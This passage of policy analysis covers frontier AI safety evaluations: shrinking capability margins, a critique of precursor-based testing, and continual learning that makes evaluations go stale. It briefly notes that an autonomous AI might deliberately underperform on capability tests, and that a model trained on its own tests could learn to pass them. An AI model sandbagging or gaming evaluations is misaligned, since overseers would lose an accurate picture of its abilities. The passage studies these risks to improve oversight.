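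Margins also shrink as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model couldn't fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. Once the margin is gone, a developer has to rely on safeguards, as OpenAI expected in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI thinks many safeguards can carry over from one release to the next, but someone still has to check that a filter built for the old model works on the new one.

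Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a more basic objection in *Declare and Justify*. Developers look for precursors, which are milder skills they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors do come first, the gap is wide enough, and tests are frequent enough to fall inside it. They argue that nobody can predict the size of the gap, or even show that there is one. The UK results show that success on a hard test can arrive suddenly, although the first win on the easy range gave several months' warning.

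Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about evaluating misuse by people than about evaluating AI systems that act on their own. To assess misuse, testers can give themselves advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. To assess an autonomous system, they would have to find the true limit of its abilities, and the system might deliberately do badly. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, to have outside experts check the answers, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They believe many of these assumptions can't be justified at present, so the rule could stop much of the work on advanced AI. People who think the danger is remote will find that too disruptive. Requiring the list without the automatic halt would be much less disruptive, and it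 would let regulators see which assumptions an update had undermined.

Margins and triggers both depend on a model staying fixed between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems whose weights change as people use them. In its example, a coding assistant learns from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss software flaws, and becomes better at exploiting those flaws. It also learns that users who object to a refusal are usually honest, so it starts to refuse less. After six months, the evaluation no longer describes the model, even though nobody released an update.

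Continual learning changes a model's weights, whereas the notes a chatbot saves about its users leave the weights alone and can be deleted. Each test might become training material, so frequent testing could teach the model to pass tests. The Initiative suggests logging what the model has learned and setting drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation once the model had moved a set distance from the tested version. It also suggests keeping the parts of a model that learn separate from those responsible for safety.

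None of these ideas is fully developed. A drift bound needs a measure of how much a model has changed that tracks how dangerous it has become. Existing change detectors would be of little use because they would flag a change almost every time the model learned something. In January 2026, the Initiative noted that leading models did not yet use continual learning at scale.
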